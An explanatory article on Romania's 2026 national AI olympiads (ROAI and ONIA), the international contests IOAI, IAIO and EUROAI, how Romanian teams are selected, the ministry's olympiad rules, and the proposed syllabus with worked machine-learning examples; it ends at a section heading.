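# Romania's 2026 national AI olympiad (ROAI) and how its international teams are chosen

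## What is an AI olympiad, and which international ones do Romanian students enter?

The Romanian Artificial Intelligence Olympiad (Olimpiada Română de Inteligență Artificială, ROAI) is a national competition in which high school students solve problems by training AI models. The Nitro Association ran it in 2026 with several universities, and its national stage took place in April. The strongest finalists then compete for places on Romania's international teams. The education ministry backs a second national contest, the Olimpiada Națională de Inteligență Artificială (ONIA). Students qualify for two international olympiads, IAIO and EUROAI, through ROAI, and for a third, IOAI, through ONIA.

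The international AI olympiads all follow the pattern of the international science olympiads, annual contests for high school students that each cover one subject. The most famous are in mathematics and informatics. According to IOAI's *About*, the contests are meant for the four to six best students from each country, so countries run national olympiads to find them.

### What a contestant does

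In an AI olympiad, students write code that finds a procedure from examples, whereas in an ordinary programming contest they work out the procedure themselves and code it.

Suppose the task is to separate spam from ordinary email. The organisers hand out several thousand messages, each with its correct label. The contestant picks a model, which is a mathematical formula that uses many adjustable numbers to turn a message into a label. At first the numbers are arbitrary, so the labels are no better than guesses. Training adjusts the numbers, over many passes through the examples, until the model's labels match the correct ones as often as possible. The contestant then runs the trained model on new messages and submits the resulting labels, called predictions.

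A model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training examples, so matching them well proves little. The organisers therefore score predictions on a hidden test set, data whose correct answers the contestants cannot see. The formula that turns predictions into a score is called the metric. The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, so 850 right out of 1,000 is 85%. But accuracy can mislead. If only 50 of the 1,000 messages are spam, a program that labels every message ordinary scores 95% without catching any spam, so another metric would suit that task better. The organisers usually also supply a baseline, a deliberately simple solution that contestants must beat to earn any points.

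Some tasks are quite different. Before the 2026 IOAI, students trained a model to steer a delivery robot past obstacles, first to a package and then to the right address, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date* (2026). Another problem, a version of Twenty Questions, was to identify a hidden animal from roughly 1,400 possibilities with at most 15 yes-or-no questions. Eleven questions would be enough if each split the remaining animals in half, since that can distinguish up to 2,048 animals. The other four allow for uneven splits.

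IOAI's *Call For Tasks* for 2027 asks for problems that are hard to solve with standard methods alone and that reward partial progress. It also asks that the code run in under ten minutes on a modest graphics processor, so that students spend their time on the problem instead of waiting.

### Three contests with similar names

IOAI and IAIO are separate competitions with different organisers, and a medal in one is not evidence of results in the other. They are easy to confuse because their abbreviations have the same four letters, their full names mean the same thing, and both have links to UNESCO. The abbreviation "ROAI" can also be confusing, because IOAI's regulations use it for any regional olympiad in AI, a meaning unrelated to the Romanian contest.

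| Abbreviation | Full name | First edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOAI | International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence | Burgas, August 2024 | Astana, 2–8 August |
| IAIO | International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad | Riyadh, September 2024 | Ljubljana, 23–27 February |
| EUROAI | European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, announced as the Central European Olympiad (CEOAI) | Cluj-Napoca, July 2026 | Cluj-Napoca, 14–19 July |

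### IOAI

IOAI is the largest of the three. The LERAI Foundation, a non-profit registered in Bulgaria in December 2023, legally owns it, and Elena Marinova, one of its five initiators, chairs the board. The first edition, in Burgas, Bulgaria, drew 41 teams from 32 countries and territories. Romania sent a team and so counts as a founding country. The highest body is formally a General Assembly in which every accredited country has a representative, but each country has one vote, while each board member has two and each member of the foundation has three.

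The contest has grown fast. Beijing hosted 310 students from 63 countries and territories in 2025. *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from TÜBİTAK, the Turkish body behind Turkey's team, reports 473 students from 108 countries in 2026, about 50% more students than the year before. The Times of Central Asia reported more than 500 students from 106 countries while the event was under way, but TÜBİTAK's figure is probably better because it is more exact and dates from two weeks after the event.

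Each country may enter up to two teams, each with four contestants and a leader, according to DKNews' *500 Young AI Talents from 103 Countries Gather in Astana* (2026). IOAI's *Registration 2026* listed standard fees of €2,100 for the first team and €3,500 for the second, which could enter only if there was room.

According to IOAI's *Contest Rules*, the 2026 olympiad consisted of an Individual Contest, a Team Challenge and a GAITE contest. The Beijing olympiad had the same three contests, which IOAI (2025) describes in detail.

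Only the **Individual Contest** counts towards medals. About a month beforehand, students receive three problems to work on at home, without credit. The first six-hour session builds on those problems, and the second has new ones. In Astana, the sessions were on 4 and 6 August, and students worked in Python. Teammates may not communicate during the contest. According to the schedule in IOAI's *Republic of Kazakhstan*, team leaders began translating the problems at five in the morning and then stayed in quarantine until half an hour after the start.

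Under the 2025 medal rule, about half of the contestants win a medal. Each cut-off is the highest score that lets through at least a twelfth of the contestants for gold, a quarter for gold and silver combined, and half for all medals. With 240 contestants and no ties, that makes 20 golds, 40 silvers and 60 bronzes. A student without a medal still gets an honourable mention if, on at least one of the two days, fewer than half of the contestants scored higher.

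In the **Team Challenge**, teammates work together on a task that changes every year. In Burgas they used existing AI tools to make an album cover and a music video for a Bulgarian pop star. In Astana they programmed robots. IOAI's *Community Meeting* (2026) set out preparation at home from 10 July, a simulation round for every team on 3 August, then practice on physical Galbot robots for the ten best teams and a final on 7 August. The difficulty is that code that works in a simulator may fail on a real robot. Under the 2025 rules, the three best teams receive trophies.

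**GAITE** (Global AI Talent Empowerment) is an easier version of the Individual Contest for countries with little olympiad history. In 2026, IOAI described it as its normal competition plus hints. In 2025, the second day's problems were also simpler. GAITE contestants have their own scoreboard and receive awards at three levels instead of medals. A country can stay in GAITE for at most five years and cannot return after leaving. Romania does not qualify because only countries that have never taken part in IOAI can enter.

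Astana also hosted IOAI's *AI Model Track*, an event for AI systems rather than students. Laboratories entered systems that had to write and submit their own solutions to the contest problems, with medals for the best.

The olympiad was originally due to be held in Abu Dhabi, hosted by the university MBZUAI. On 21 March 2026 IOAI (2026) announced that it and the university had jointly decided to move it to Astana, "following the recent developments in the Middle East". Marinova, who signed the announcement, did not specify which developments, but called the move a precaution and said the contestants' safety came first. Astana offered easy travel, government support and the chance to keep the August dates. The local organiser, the Competitive Programming Federation of Kazakhstan, had recently hosted the international chemistry and biology olympiads. The website of Macedonian IAIO, North Macedonia's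 selection contest, still lists Abu Dhabi as the location of IOAI 2026.

### IAIO

IAIO started in Riyadh, a month after IOAI. Two research centres under the auspices of UNESCO, IRCAI in Slovenia and ICAIRE in Saudi Arabia, organised it with the Saudi data and AI authority, SDAIA. IRCAI (2024) reported that 90 students from 25 countries took part.

John Shawe-Taylor, a professor who holds a UNESCO chair in artificial intelligence, is the elected president of IAIO and also directs IRCAI, the centre that organised the olympiad's second edition. IRCAI first planned that edition for 2025 but held it in Ljubljana in February 2026, under the name International Winter Artificial Intelligence Olympiad. IRCAI's *IAIO 2026 Successfully Concluded* (2026) reports that 98 students from 24 countries attended. The University of Bucharest's *Outstanding results for Romania at the International Artificial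 Intelligence Olympiad (IAIO)* gives 95 students from 25 countries, and IRCAI (2026) had expected 102 from 26 shortly before the event. The first figures are the most trustworthy because they are the organiser's own count from after the event.

Teams have up to four students, who compete individually, as Al Riyadh Daily's *Global Entrants Flock to Riyadh for International AI Olympiad* (2024) explained before the first edition. Romania sent four to Ljubljana. The contest there had two rounds:

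- The Scientific Round was a theory exam with questions in mathematics, logic, physics and data science.
- The Practical Round took place on Zindi, a platform for data science competitions, where students wrote programs for problems to do with sustainability.

Ethics is the part of the contest whose role is least clear. In 2024 IRCAI wrote that the contest evaluated students on ethical issues as well as on their knowledge of AI, and the University of Bucharest mentions problems with "complex ethical dilemmas". For 2026, IRCAI described no separate ethics round and gave no share of the marks for ethics. It wrote only that the organisers encouraged fair, inclusive, unbiased and accountable solutions. Ethics is part of at least one country's preparation, as the North Macedonian study guide has a session on the societal impact of AI alongside technical topics such as reinforcement learning.

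In Ljubljana, 9 students won gold, 15 silver and 24 bronze, and 14 received honourable mentions. For Riyadh, the Saudi Gazette reported 8 gold, 16 silver and 20 bronze medals. In both years, just under half of the contestants won a medal and about a quarter won gold or silver. IAIO therefore seems to award medals in proportions close to IOAI's, though this is inferred from the counts, not taken from a published rule.

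The University of Bucharest calls IAIO the only international AI olympiad that systematically tests both theory and practice. The university has a stake, since two of its staff accompanied the Romanian team, but the theory exam does distinguish IAIO from the IOAI of 2025 and 2026. This difference may shrink, because IOAI is inviting more theoretical problems for its 2027 edition in Singapore, including some for pen and paper.

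### EUROAI

Romania hosted the youngest of the three contests. IOAI's *Central European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced it in December, with Babeș-Bolyai University in Cluj-Napoca as host and the education ministry and the Nitro Association as co-organisers. The organisers planned two days of practical challenges on the Nitro AI Judge, the website that ROAI also uses. Countries outside Europe could come as guests, and others could take part unofficially online.

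Reported attendance figures differ widely. On the opening day, Agerpres' *Over 200 students from 32 countries participate in Central European Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported more than 200 students from 32 countries. Three days later, UOI's *Європейська ШІ 2026* (2026), a report on the Ukrainian team, gave 94 contestants from 24 countries. UOI's figure is the better one for contestants on site. It fits teams of four, the size Ukraine sent, and UOI repeats it in noting that the winner beat 93 others. Agerpres' figure may include online participants, but Agerpres did not break it down.

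The name changed at about the same time. Babeș-Bolyai University's *Programme* (2026) for the opening ceremony on 15 July still used "Central European Olympiad", but by 18 July UOI was calling it the European Olympiad and giving the older name as an alternative. CEOAI and EUROAI are the same event. The original name echoed the Central European Olympiad in Informatics, a long-running programming contest. The new olympiad was intended as its "younger sister", in UOI's phrase. Neither organisation explained the change, but a likely reason is that the field of 24 countries extended beyond Central Europe.

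Its affiliation is less clear. The December announcement on IOAI's website said the contest followed "the IOAI structure", while UOI wrote that it followed IAIO standards. UOI's general description, *European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same wording, so this is unlikely to be a typo. *Central-Eurpean Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*, from the host, Babeș-Bolyai University, refers only to the structure of "international AI olympiads" in general.

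EUROAI appears to be an independent contest with a format close to IOAI's and organisers close to IAIO. Its two days of practical model training resemble IOAI's Individual Contest, and the announced programme had no counterpart to IAIO's theory exam. But a regional olympiad needs a vote of IOAI's board to become affiliated with IOAI, and in October 2026 IOAI's *Regional Olympiads in AI* still had "TBA" in place of a European contest. EUROAI is connected to IAIO through Romania. ROAI selects for both events, and in February 2026 IAIO elected two Romanians to its committees: Chris Luntraru, a doctoral student in Bucharest, and Carla Crivoi of the University of Bucharest. EUROAI has its own board, however, and elected members to it in Cluj.

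## What took place in April 2026, and why were there two national olympiads?

ROAI and ONIA each held a national stage in April 2026. In 2025 Romania had a single AI olympiad, which used both names, and most of the institutions behind the 2026 contests worked on it together.

| | 2025 olympiad | ROAI 2026 | ONIA 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National stage | 16–19 May 2025 | April 2026, exact dates unknown | 17–20 April 2026 |
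| Venue | University of Bucharest | Genesis College, Bucharest (as announced) | Politehnica Bucharest |
| Finalists | Over 150 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Selects for | IOAI 2025, IAIO 2026 | EUROAI 2026, IAIO 2027 | IOAI 2026 |

### The ROAI national stage

The University of Bucharest described the plans for ROAI in its article on the Ljubljana olympiad. The local round ran from 31 January to 15 February and attracted 534 registrations. A county round was to follow at partner centres, and then the national stage at Genesis College, a private school in Bucharest.

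The fullest account from after the event is Agerpres' *Olimpiada Europeană de Inteligență Artificială* (2026), a press release about EUROAI that the news agency carried in July. It lists Genesis College and the Tudor Vianu National College of Computer Science, a Bucharest high school, as partners in the ROAI stages. The Nitro Association, Babeș-Bolyai University, the University of Bucharest and Alexandru Ioan Cuza University in Iași supported them. The final therefore probably went ahead at Genesis College, but this is not certain because the release does not match schools to stages.

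Nitro did more than provide support. The University of Bucharest counts it among the main organisers of the selection for IAIO, and Babeș-Bolyai University wrote that Romania would select its teams for both EUROAI and the 2027 IAIO through Nitro's website. The press release's passage on ROAI also includes thanks to four named outside supporters, including the trading firm Jane Street.

Little is known about the programme. The release describes the selection stages as a whole, in which students trained their own models to solve original problems in machine learning and deep learning. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses models with many layers of calculation. Neither the university nor the release gives the dates of the national stage, the number of finalists or the names of the prizewinners.

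The figure of 534 covers everyone who registered for the first round, not just the finalists. The eight students who later represented Romania at EUROAI are not a list of prizewinners, and they were not necessarily the best eight in April, because the organisers planned a training camp between the national stage and the choice of teams.

### The ONIA national stage

ONIA's final is better documented. It took place from 17 to 20 April at the National University of Science and Technology Politehnica Bucharest, according to HRIA (2026). The Romanian Hub for Artificial Intelligence (HRIA), which helped organise the final, is a national project that supports AI research and cooperation between universities, companies and public institutions.

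The finalists were the high school students with the best results in the county round. The organisers ranked each grade separately, so ONIA had a winner in every grade instead of one national champion. The education ministry awarded the official prizes and medals, and the top students moved on to the national squad. HRIA describes the tasks as a mix of theory and practice that required students to understand the concepts and build working solutions.

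HRIA was one of ONIA's partners, and its director, Adina Florea, was also president of ONIA's scientific committee. In her closing speech, she called HRIA's involvement "a direct investment" in Romania's AI and in the students who would develop it. She also told the contestants that the country needed their ideas and discipline to matter in the field.

HRIA did not publish the number of finalists or the names of the medallists, so the size of the final is unknown for ONIA, as it is for ROAI.

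### Where the figures of 120 to 160 students come from

Reported figures for the Romanian olympiads range from 120 to 160 students. Those with an identifiable source describe other events.

IOAI's *Romania’s National AI Olympiad (ROAI 2025) Kicks Off with Government-Backed Edition* (2025) reports more than 400 students in the 2025 county round and over 150 finalists. The article uses both names for the 2025 contest, so a reader could easily mistake these figures for those of either 2026 contest.

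*Elevii români, medaliați la Olimpiada Internațională de Inteligență Artificială de Iarnă* (2026), a report in the education newspaper Tribuna Învățământului on Romania's medals in Ljubljana, gives "over 120" as the number of students at IAIO, an international contest, from 38 countries. The figure is probably wrong even for that event, since the organiser counted 98. The same report mentions Romania's 2025 national stage, which may be how the number came to be linked with a national contest.

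The figure of 160 matches none of these counts. It should not be used for either April 2026 final without a source that ties it to a particular contest and year.

### One olympiad with two names

The University of Bucharest hosted the 2025 national stage at its Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science. The county round had taken place less than three weeks earlier, on 29 April. The national stage included a single five-hour contest, workshops led by the university's doctoral students and teaching assistants, and a closing awards ceremony.

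IOAI called the event ROAI in its headline and ONIA in the text, and referred readers to an "official ONIA website". HRIA's *Romanian National Artificial Intelligence Olympiad 2025* (2025) calls it the "National Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence", though the paper's own title is closer to the name ROAI. Tribuna Învățământului called it the Artificial Intelligence Olympiad. All of these names referred to the same contest. ROAI and ONIA did not reliably identify different contests until 2026, when each name belonged to a separate event.

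IOAI also described the 2025 edition as the first with government support. This implies an earlier one without it, which would fit with Romania having sent a team to Burgas in 2024.

What stands out about 2025 is how closely the later organisers of the two contests worked together:

- The University of Bucharest, a ROAI partner in 2026, hosted the final.
- HRIA, a co-organiser of ONIA in 2026, was already a co-organiser, and some of its members sat on the scientific committee.
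- All rounds ran on the Nitro AI Judge.
- Politehnica, the host of ONIA in 2026, hosted the last stage of selection in partnership with Nitro.

The team that went to Beijing that August had the same mix of backers. According to the University of Bucharest's *International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three people trained and coordinated it: Mihai Nan, a lecturer at Politehnica; Bogdan Miron, a student at Babeș-Bolyai; and Carla Crivoi, then a master's student in Bucharest. Miron and Crivoi also belonged to Nitro's scientific committee. Daniel Popa, of the Union of Computer Science Teachers of Romania, and Chris Luntraru travelled with the team as observers.

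### How one contest became two

By spring 2026 the groups had split. Politehnica and HRIA were running ONIA with the ministry's support, while Nitro was running ROAI with the universities of Bucharest, Cluj-Napoca and Iași.

The change came after August 2025, when there was still a joint team in Beijing, and was probably complete by 31 January 2026, when ROAI's first round opened. It was certainly complete when the University of Bucharest wrote about the Ljubljana results, because the university described ROAI as the route to IAIO and EUROAI without mentioning IOAI.

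The ministry had ties to both sides, so the split was not simply between a state contest and a private one. It awarded ONIA's medals and also co-organised EUROAI, for which ROAI selected the Romanian team. Babeș-Bolyai University named the ministry and the Cluj County Inspectorate, the local school authority, as joint hosts of the event. Work by people at Politehnica also extended beyond ONIA. Luntraru, a doctoral student there, served on IAIO's technical committee in 2026.

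No organiser gave a reason for the split in the accounts cited here. HRIA wrote about ONIA and the University of Bucharest wrote about ROAI, but neither mentioned the other olympiad. The press release that Agerpres carried comes closest to acknowledging the split. It says that several national AI olympiads in Romania use the Nitro AI Judge, but does not explain why there are several. It also reports that the ministry decided Romania should take part in EUROAI as a guest delegation. Because the release gives no grounds for that decision, it is weak evidence of a dispute several months earlier.

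Nothing in the public record indicates whether the split came from a disagreement, an agreed division of labour or something else.

### What the ministry requires of a national olympiad

The rules for official school competitions changed between the single olympiad of 2025 and the two of 2026. The education ministry's Order 6727/2025, *Ordin pentru aprobarea Normelor metodologice privind organizarea și desfășurarea olimpiadelor școlare* (Ministerul Educației și Cercetării, 2025), set out the new rules and replaced a framework from 2012. Minister Daniel David signed it on 25 November 2025.

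Under the order, a school olympiad is a competition of excellence based on one or more subjects in the secondary school curriculum. It may also cover fields such as linguistics, statistics or astronomy. AI is not among the examples, but the wording allows it. An olympiad normally counts as national only if students from every county and sector of Bucharest take part. The ministry also recognises a less demanding type of competition, the school contest (*concurs*), which needs students from only half of the counties and sectors to count as national.

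School inspectorates, universities and other institutions active in the field can propose a competition for recognition. A national commission assesses the proposals, and each year the minister approves the final list by order. Each national olympiad also needs its own regulation, which a state secretary must approve.

The ministry keeps control of a listed olympiad even when others help to run it. County inspectorates or centres of excellence (which give extra teaching to gifted students) organise the county round, using problems supplied through the National Centre for Curriculum and Evaluation. The ministry's departments and a designated inspectorate are responsible for the national stage. Universities, professional associations and non-governmental organisations may be partners, and sponsorship is allowed. A central commission, whose members the state secretary approves, writes the problems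 and marks the work. It must post the problems and the marking scheme within three hours after the exam ends, and students can appeal against their marks.

HRIA's account of ONIA fits this model well. Students qualified through a county round, a university hosted the final and the ministry awarded the prizes. It is unknown whether ROAI met the requirements or whether its organisers ever proposed it for the list. The University of Bucharest says ROAI's county round took place at "partner county centers", so some counties may not have taken part.

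The list of national olympiads can include only one for each school subject, module or field of vocational training. If the ministry treats AI as a subject, ROAI and ONIA could not both be on the list. However, the rule does not mention olympiads that combine several subjects, so the limit might not apply if the ministry puts AI in that category.

This rule would explain why the ministry recognised only one contest, but not why the organisers of a joint olympiad decided to run two. The timing suggests a connection to the split, but none of the organisers has cited the rule as a reason.

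The number of students who can reach the final depends on how the ministry classifies the olympiad. In a subject olympiad, each of 47 units (Romania's 41 counties and Bucharest's six sectors) gets one place per grade. If all 47 hold a county round, the ministry finances 23 more places per grade (43 in mathematics, informatics, physics, chemistry and biology) for the best remaining students in the country. The usual maximum is therefore 70 students per grade, or 280 across four grades.

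If only some units hold the round, the number of extra places shrinks in proportion. With 30 units, for instance, there would be 15 extra places per grade (23 × 30 / 47, rounded up).

An olympiad that combines several subjects is much smaller. Each unit gets two places for the whole competition, and there are 12 extra places, for a maximum of 2 × 47 + 12 = 106. In both types, a student needs at least 60 points in the county round to qualify, so a difficult paper can leave places empty. A state secretary can approve a larger final in justified cases.

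The rules for a subject olympiad would thus allow a final of 120 to 160 students, while the other rules would require special approval. ONIA's separate rankings by grade suggest that it follows the subject model, which makes a final of that size plausible but doesn't confirm the figure.

Edupedu's *Programa pentru Olimpiada Academică de Inteligență Artificială* (2025), a proposed syllabus from December, introduces a third name. Its title means "Syllabus for the Academic Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence", but neither contest used that name in April. The syllabus is an annex to a specific regulation, the type of document the ministry requires for a national olympiad, which suggests that it is for ONIA.

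The syllabus provides for a local round before the county round. ROAI had a local round, whereas HRIA describes ONIA as starting at county level. This does not rule out ONIA, because inspectorates may skip the school and local rounds if few students or schools can take part. The syllabus is probably ONIA's, but this is unconfirmed.

### What recognition brings

The ministry can approve a competition as financed or unfinanced, so a place on its list does not guarantee money. The national commission draws up the budget for national competitions, for international ones held in Romania and for sending Romanian teams abroad. Students and teachers pay nothing to take part, and organisers cannot require them to buy books or equipment to enter.

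The ministry keeps a separate list of recognised international contests, limited to those for which students qualify through a national stage. It puts worldwide contests in one category and European or regional ones in another. For contests on the list, the minister issues orders authorising the Romanian team to take part.

National prizewinners receive diplomas signed by the ministry's leadership. ONIA's winners also received medals from the ministry, but HRIA does not mention prize money.

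The four students who went to Ljubljana in February 2026 had qualified through the 2025 olympiad, which the government supported, but Nitro paid all their participation fees and travel costs.

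## What do contestants have to know?

Contestants must be able to program in Python, prepare data and train models, and each round adds harder methods. The most detailed list of topics is a proposed syllabus for the 2025–26 school year, which Edupedu published in December 2025. It is unknown whether ROAI or ONIA adopted it, or with what changes.

### Whose syllabus is it?

The document's form suggests that it is for ONIA, but the advice at the end suggests ROAI, which Nitro ran. In that advice, the drafters recommend opening an account on the Nitro AI Judge, practising on its problems, and using Nitro's YouTube channel, which has lessons for every stage and recordings of courses for earlier national squads.

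Neither clue is decisive, since other Romanian AI olympiads also use Nitro's platform and the organisers may have started writing the text together before they split. The syllabus is good evidence of what Romanian organisers expected of students in December 2025, but weaker evidence of what the April problems tested.

### Topics by stage and grade

Each stage includes the topics of the stages before it, and students in grades 11 and 12 have a few extra topics.

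| Stage | All grades (9–12) | Grades 11–12 only |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Python, data preparation, search, basic supervised learning | None |
| County | Heuristics for search, ensembles, clustering, basic text and image processing | Dimensionality reduction |
| National | Word vectors, image augmentation, neural networks | Reinforcement learning |

After the national stage, the selection exam for the national squad covers the topics of all four grades, so a ninth-grader who wants a place has to learn reinforcement learning too. The exams for the international teams also include topics that are not listed in the syllabus.

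### Local stage: Python, search and simple models

The Python topics are those of a first programming course: conditions, loops, lists, two-dimensional arrays, functions and classes. Students must also be able to read and write text files, images and CSV files, which store tables as plain text.

Data preparation means filling in missing values and bringing columns of numbers to a common scale. Many models cannot handle gaps, and some give too much weight to columns with large numbers. If the ages in a table run from 10 to 20, for example, one common method turns an age of 15 into (15 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.5. The student should scale the test data with the training data's minimum and maximum, because otherwise the same age could become two different numbers.

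The **search** topics come from an older branch of AI, in which a program works through possible moves instead of learning from examples. Breadth-first search (BFS) checks every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on. Depth-first search (DFS) follows one path to its end before trying another. Students also need to know constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that satisfy a set of rules, as in a sudoku or a school timetable.

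A* (pronounced "A star") is a faster way to find a short route. For each position, it adds the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance left, called a heuristic, then continues from the position with the lowest total. Suppose one position is 3 km from the start and about 7 km from the goal, and another is 5 km from the start and about 4 km from the goal. The totals are 10 and 9, so A* continues from the second. At the county stage, students must also understand the heuristic. If it never exceeds the true remaining distance, A* finds a shortest route. Straight-line distance on a map meets this condition because no road can be shorter.

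Minimax is a method for choosing moves in two-player games, assuming that the opponent will reply as well as possible. Suppose move A allows replies that leave the player with 3 or 5 points, and move B allows replies that leave 1 or 9. The opponent would choose the reply that leaves 3 after A and the one that leaves 1 after B, so the player should choose A and give up the chance of 9.

The rest of the local stage is **supervised learning**, which means learning from examples with correct answers. Linear regression predicts a number, such as a price. Logistic regression predicts a probability, such as the chance that a message is spam. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It then turns the sum, z, into a probability, p:

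p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Large positive sums give probabilities close to 1, and large negative sums give probabilities close to 0.

Take a spam filter whose only input is the number of links in a message. Its weight starts at 0. The first training message has 2 links and is spam, so its label is 1. One step of training then works like this:

1. The sum is 0 × 2 = 0, so the filter predicts a probability of 0.50.
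2. The error is the prediction minus the label: 0.50 − 1 = −0.50.
3. Multiplying the error by the input gives −0.50 × 2 = −1. This is the slope of the loss, the number that measures how wrong the prediction is. A negative slope means that a larger weight would reduce the loss.
4. The learning rate, which sets the size of the step, is 0.1. The new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.1.
5. The new sum is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.55.

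The prediction has moved a little towards the correct answer. A real filter has many inputs and usually a constant term, and it repeats this step over thousands of messages. The small learning rate keeps one message from having too much influence. With a rate of 10, the weight would jump to 10, and the filter would give any message with two links a spam probability of almost 1.

The syllabus includes several other supervised methods at this level. A decision tree sorts examples with a series of questions, such as whether a message has more than three links. Naive Bayes estimates how common each word is in spam and in ordinary email, then combines the evidence as if the words occurred independently. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. The syllabus lists SVMs under "Kernels", together with ridge regression and the perceptron. A kernel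 is a measure of similarity that lets these methods draw curved boundaries as well as straight ones.

### County stage: ensembles, clusters, text and images

An **ensemble** combines the predictions of several models. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. That is the chance that all three are right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384). The real gain is usually smaller because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. A random forest reduces this problem by training each of its decision trees on a random sample of the examples and random subsets of the columns. Boosting trains models one after another, each mainly to correct the errors that remain.

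**Clustering** means sorting unlabelled examples into groups. The syllabus lists k-nearest neighbours (kNN) here, but kNN is normally a supervised method because it needs labels. Suppose there are five messages:

| Links in message | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | ordinary | ordinary | spam | spam | spam |

To classify a new message with 5 links, kNN with k = 3 finds the three closest messages, which have 6, 7 and 2 links. Two of the three are spam, so it predicts spam.

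K-means, which does belong under clustering, wouldn't use the labels. If it starts with two centres at 1 and 9, it assigns each message to the nearer centre, which gives the groups 1, 2 and 6, 7, 9. It then moves each centre to the average of its group, 1.5 and 7.33, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Here the groups stay the same after the centres move. K-means finds two groups but doesn't identify which one is spam. Listing kNN under clustering was probably a slip, perhaps because the names are similar.

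The main **text** methods turn words into numbers. A bag of words counts how often each word appears and ignores the order. Very common words dominate these counts, so TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) reduces their weight. It multiplies each word's count by the natural logarithm of a ratio, the total number of texts divided by the number that contain the word.

With four messages, a word that appears in only one gets ln(4/1) = 1.39, a word in two gets ln(4/2) = 0.69, and a word in all four gets ln(4/4) = 0. If "prize" appears three times in one message and in no other, its value for that message is 3 × ln(4/1) = 4.16. If "the" appears ten times in every message, its value is still 0.

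Some software uses a variant of this formula. By default, scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, adds 1 to both numbers in the fraction and then adds 1 to the logarithm. A word that appears in all four messages then gets ln(5/5) + 1 = 1 instead of 0, which can matter a lot in some problems.

For images, the syllabus has only the general heading "image processing". A computer stores a black-and-white image as a grid of brightness values, often from 0 to 255, and a colour image as three such grids. Basic processing includes resizing, cropping and changing the contrast.

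Students in grades 11 and 12 also need **dimensionality reduction**, which replaces many columns of data with a few that keep most of the information. For example, if a table gives people's heights in both centimetres and inches, one column is enough. The methods also work when columns overlap only partly.

### National stage: neural networks

A neural network is a model with several layers, each of which does calculations on the previous layer's results. The perceptron, its simplest predecessor, compares a single weighted sum with a threshold and cannot solve some simple problems.

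Suppose that an alarm should ring when exactly one of two switches is on. No single weighted sum can do this. Each switch alone must push the sum above the threshold, so both together would push it higher still. An extra layer solves the problem. Let s be the number of switches that are on, and let the extra layer calculate two values:

- the first value is s
- the second value is s − 1, or 0 if that would be negative

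The output is the first value minus twice the second. With no switch on, it is 0 − 2 × 0 = 0. With one switch on, it is 1 − 2 × 0 = 1, and with both on, it is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0.

Real networks learn their weights through training. **Backpropagation** works out how much each weight contributed to the error, starting from the output and moving back through the layers. Take a chain of two weights, 2 and 3, with an input of 1. The output is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, but the correct answer is 5, so the error is 1. A small change to the first weight changes the output by 3 times that amount, because the second weight multiplies it by 3. For the same reason, a small change to the second weight changes the output by 2 times that amount. If the loss is half the squared error, its slopes are 1 × 3 = 3 for the first weight and 1 × 2 = 2 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights become 2 − 0.05 × 3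 = 1.85 and 3 − 0.05 × 2 = 2.9. The new output is about 5.37, which is closer to 5.

The syllabus includes several refinements of this procedure. Adam and RMSProp adjust the step size for each weight. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that the network does not depend too much on any one part.

For images, students need to know **convolutional networks**, which move a small set of weights, called a filter, across the picture. For example, if a row of pixels has brightness 10, 10, 10, 200, 200 and the filter subtracts each pixel from the next, the results are 0, 0, 190, 0. The 190 marks the edge between the dark and bright parts. The network learns its filters from examples. Because it uses each filter across the whole image, it does not have to learn to detect edges separately in each position.

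Augmentation makes extra training images by altering existing ones, for instance by rotating them slightly or changing the brightness. The alterations must not change the correct label, so mirroring works for a photo of a cat but not for the letter "b", which would look like a "d".

For text, the national stage adds Word2Vec, GloVe and FastText, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. FastText also uses parts of words, so it can relate a rare form of a word to more common ones. This helps with languages such as Romanian, where one noun or verb has many forms. Recurrent networks process a text word by word and carry information forward from earlier words.

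The last topic in this group is the use of pretrained models, which others have trained on large collections of text or images. A contestant only has to adapt such a model to the task, which is often the only practical way to use a large network in a contest that lasts a few hours.

### Reinforcement learning for grades 11 and 12

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards instead of correct answers. The delivery robot in IOAI's preparation, for example, receives a reward when it reaches the package or the address, but nobody labels each turn as right or wrong.

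Students first need to know Markov decision processes, the mathematical description of such tasks. A process consists of states (where the robot is), actions (where it can move), the probability of each next state, and rewards. The next state may depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

**Q-learning** estimates the value of each action in each state. The value includes the immediate reward and the rewards that the action makes possible later. A discount makes later rewards count for less. After each action, the program updates its estimate:

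new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × best next value − old value)

Suppose the robot estimates the value of turning left at a junction as 2. It turns left and receives a reward of 1, and the best action in its new position has an estimated value of 4. With a discount of 0.9, this move suggests a value of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, which is 2.6 above the old estimate. A learning rate of 0.5 closes half the gap, so the new estimate is 2 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 3.3.

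If the same thing happened twice more, the estimate would rise to 3.95 and then to 4.28, getting closer to 4.6 each time. The robot can learn before it finishes the delivery because it uses one estimate to improve another. This is the idea behind temporal-difference learning, the group of methods that includes Q-learning. The robot must also try actions that look worse at first, or it may never find a shorter route.

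### A problem from the 2025 national stage: human or AI?

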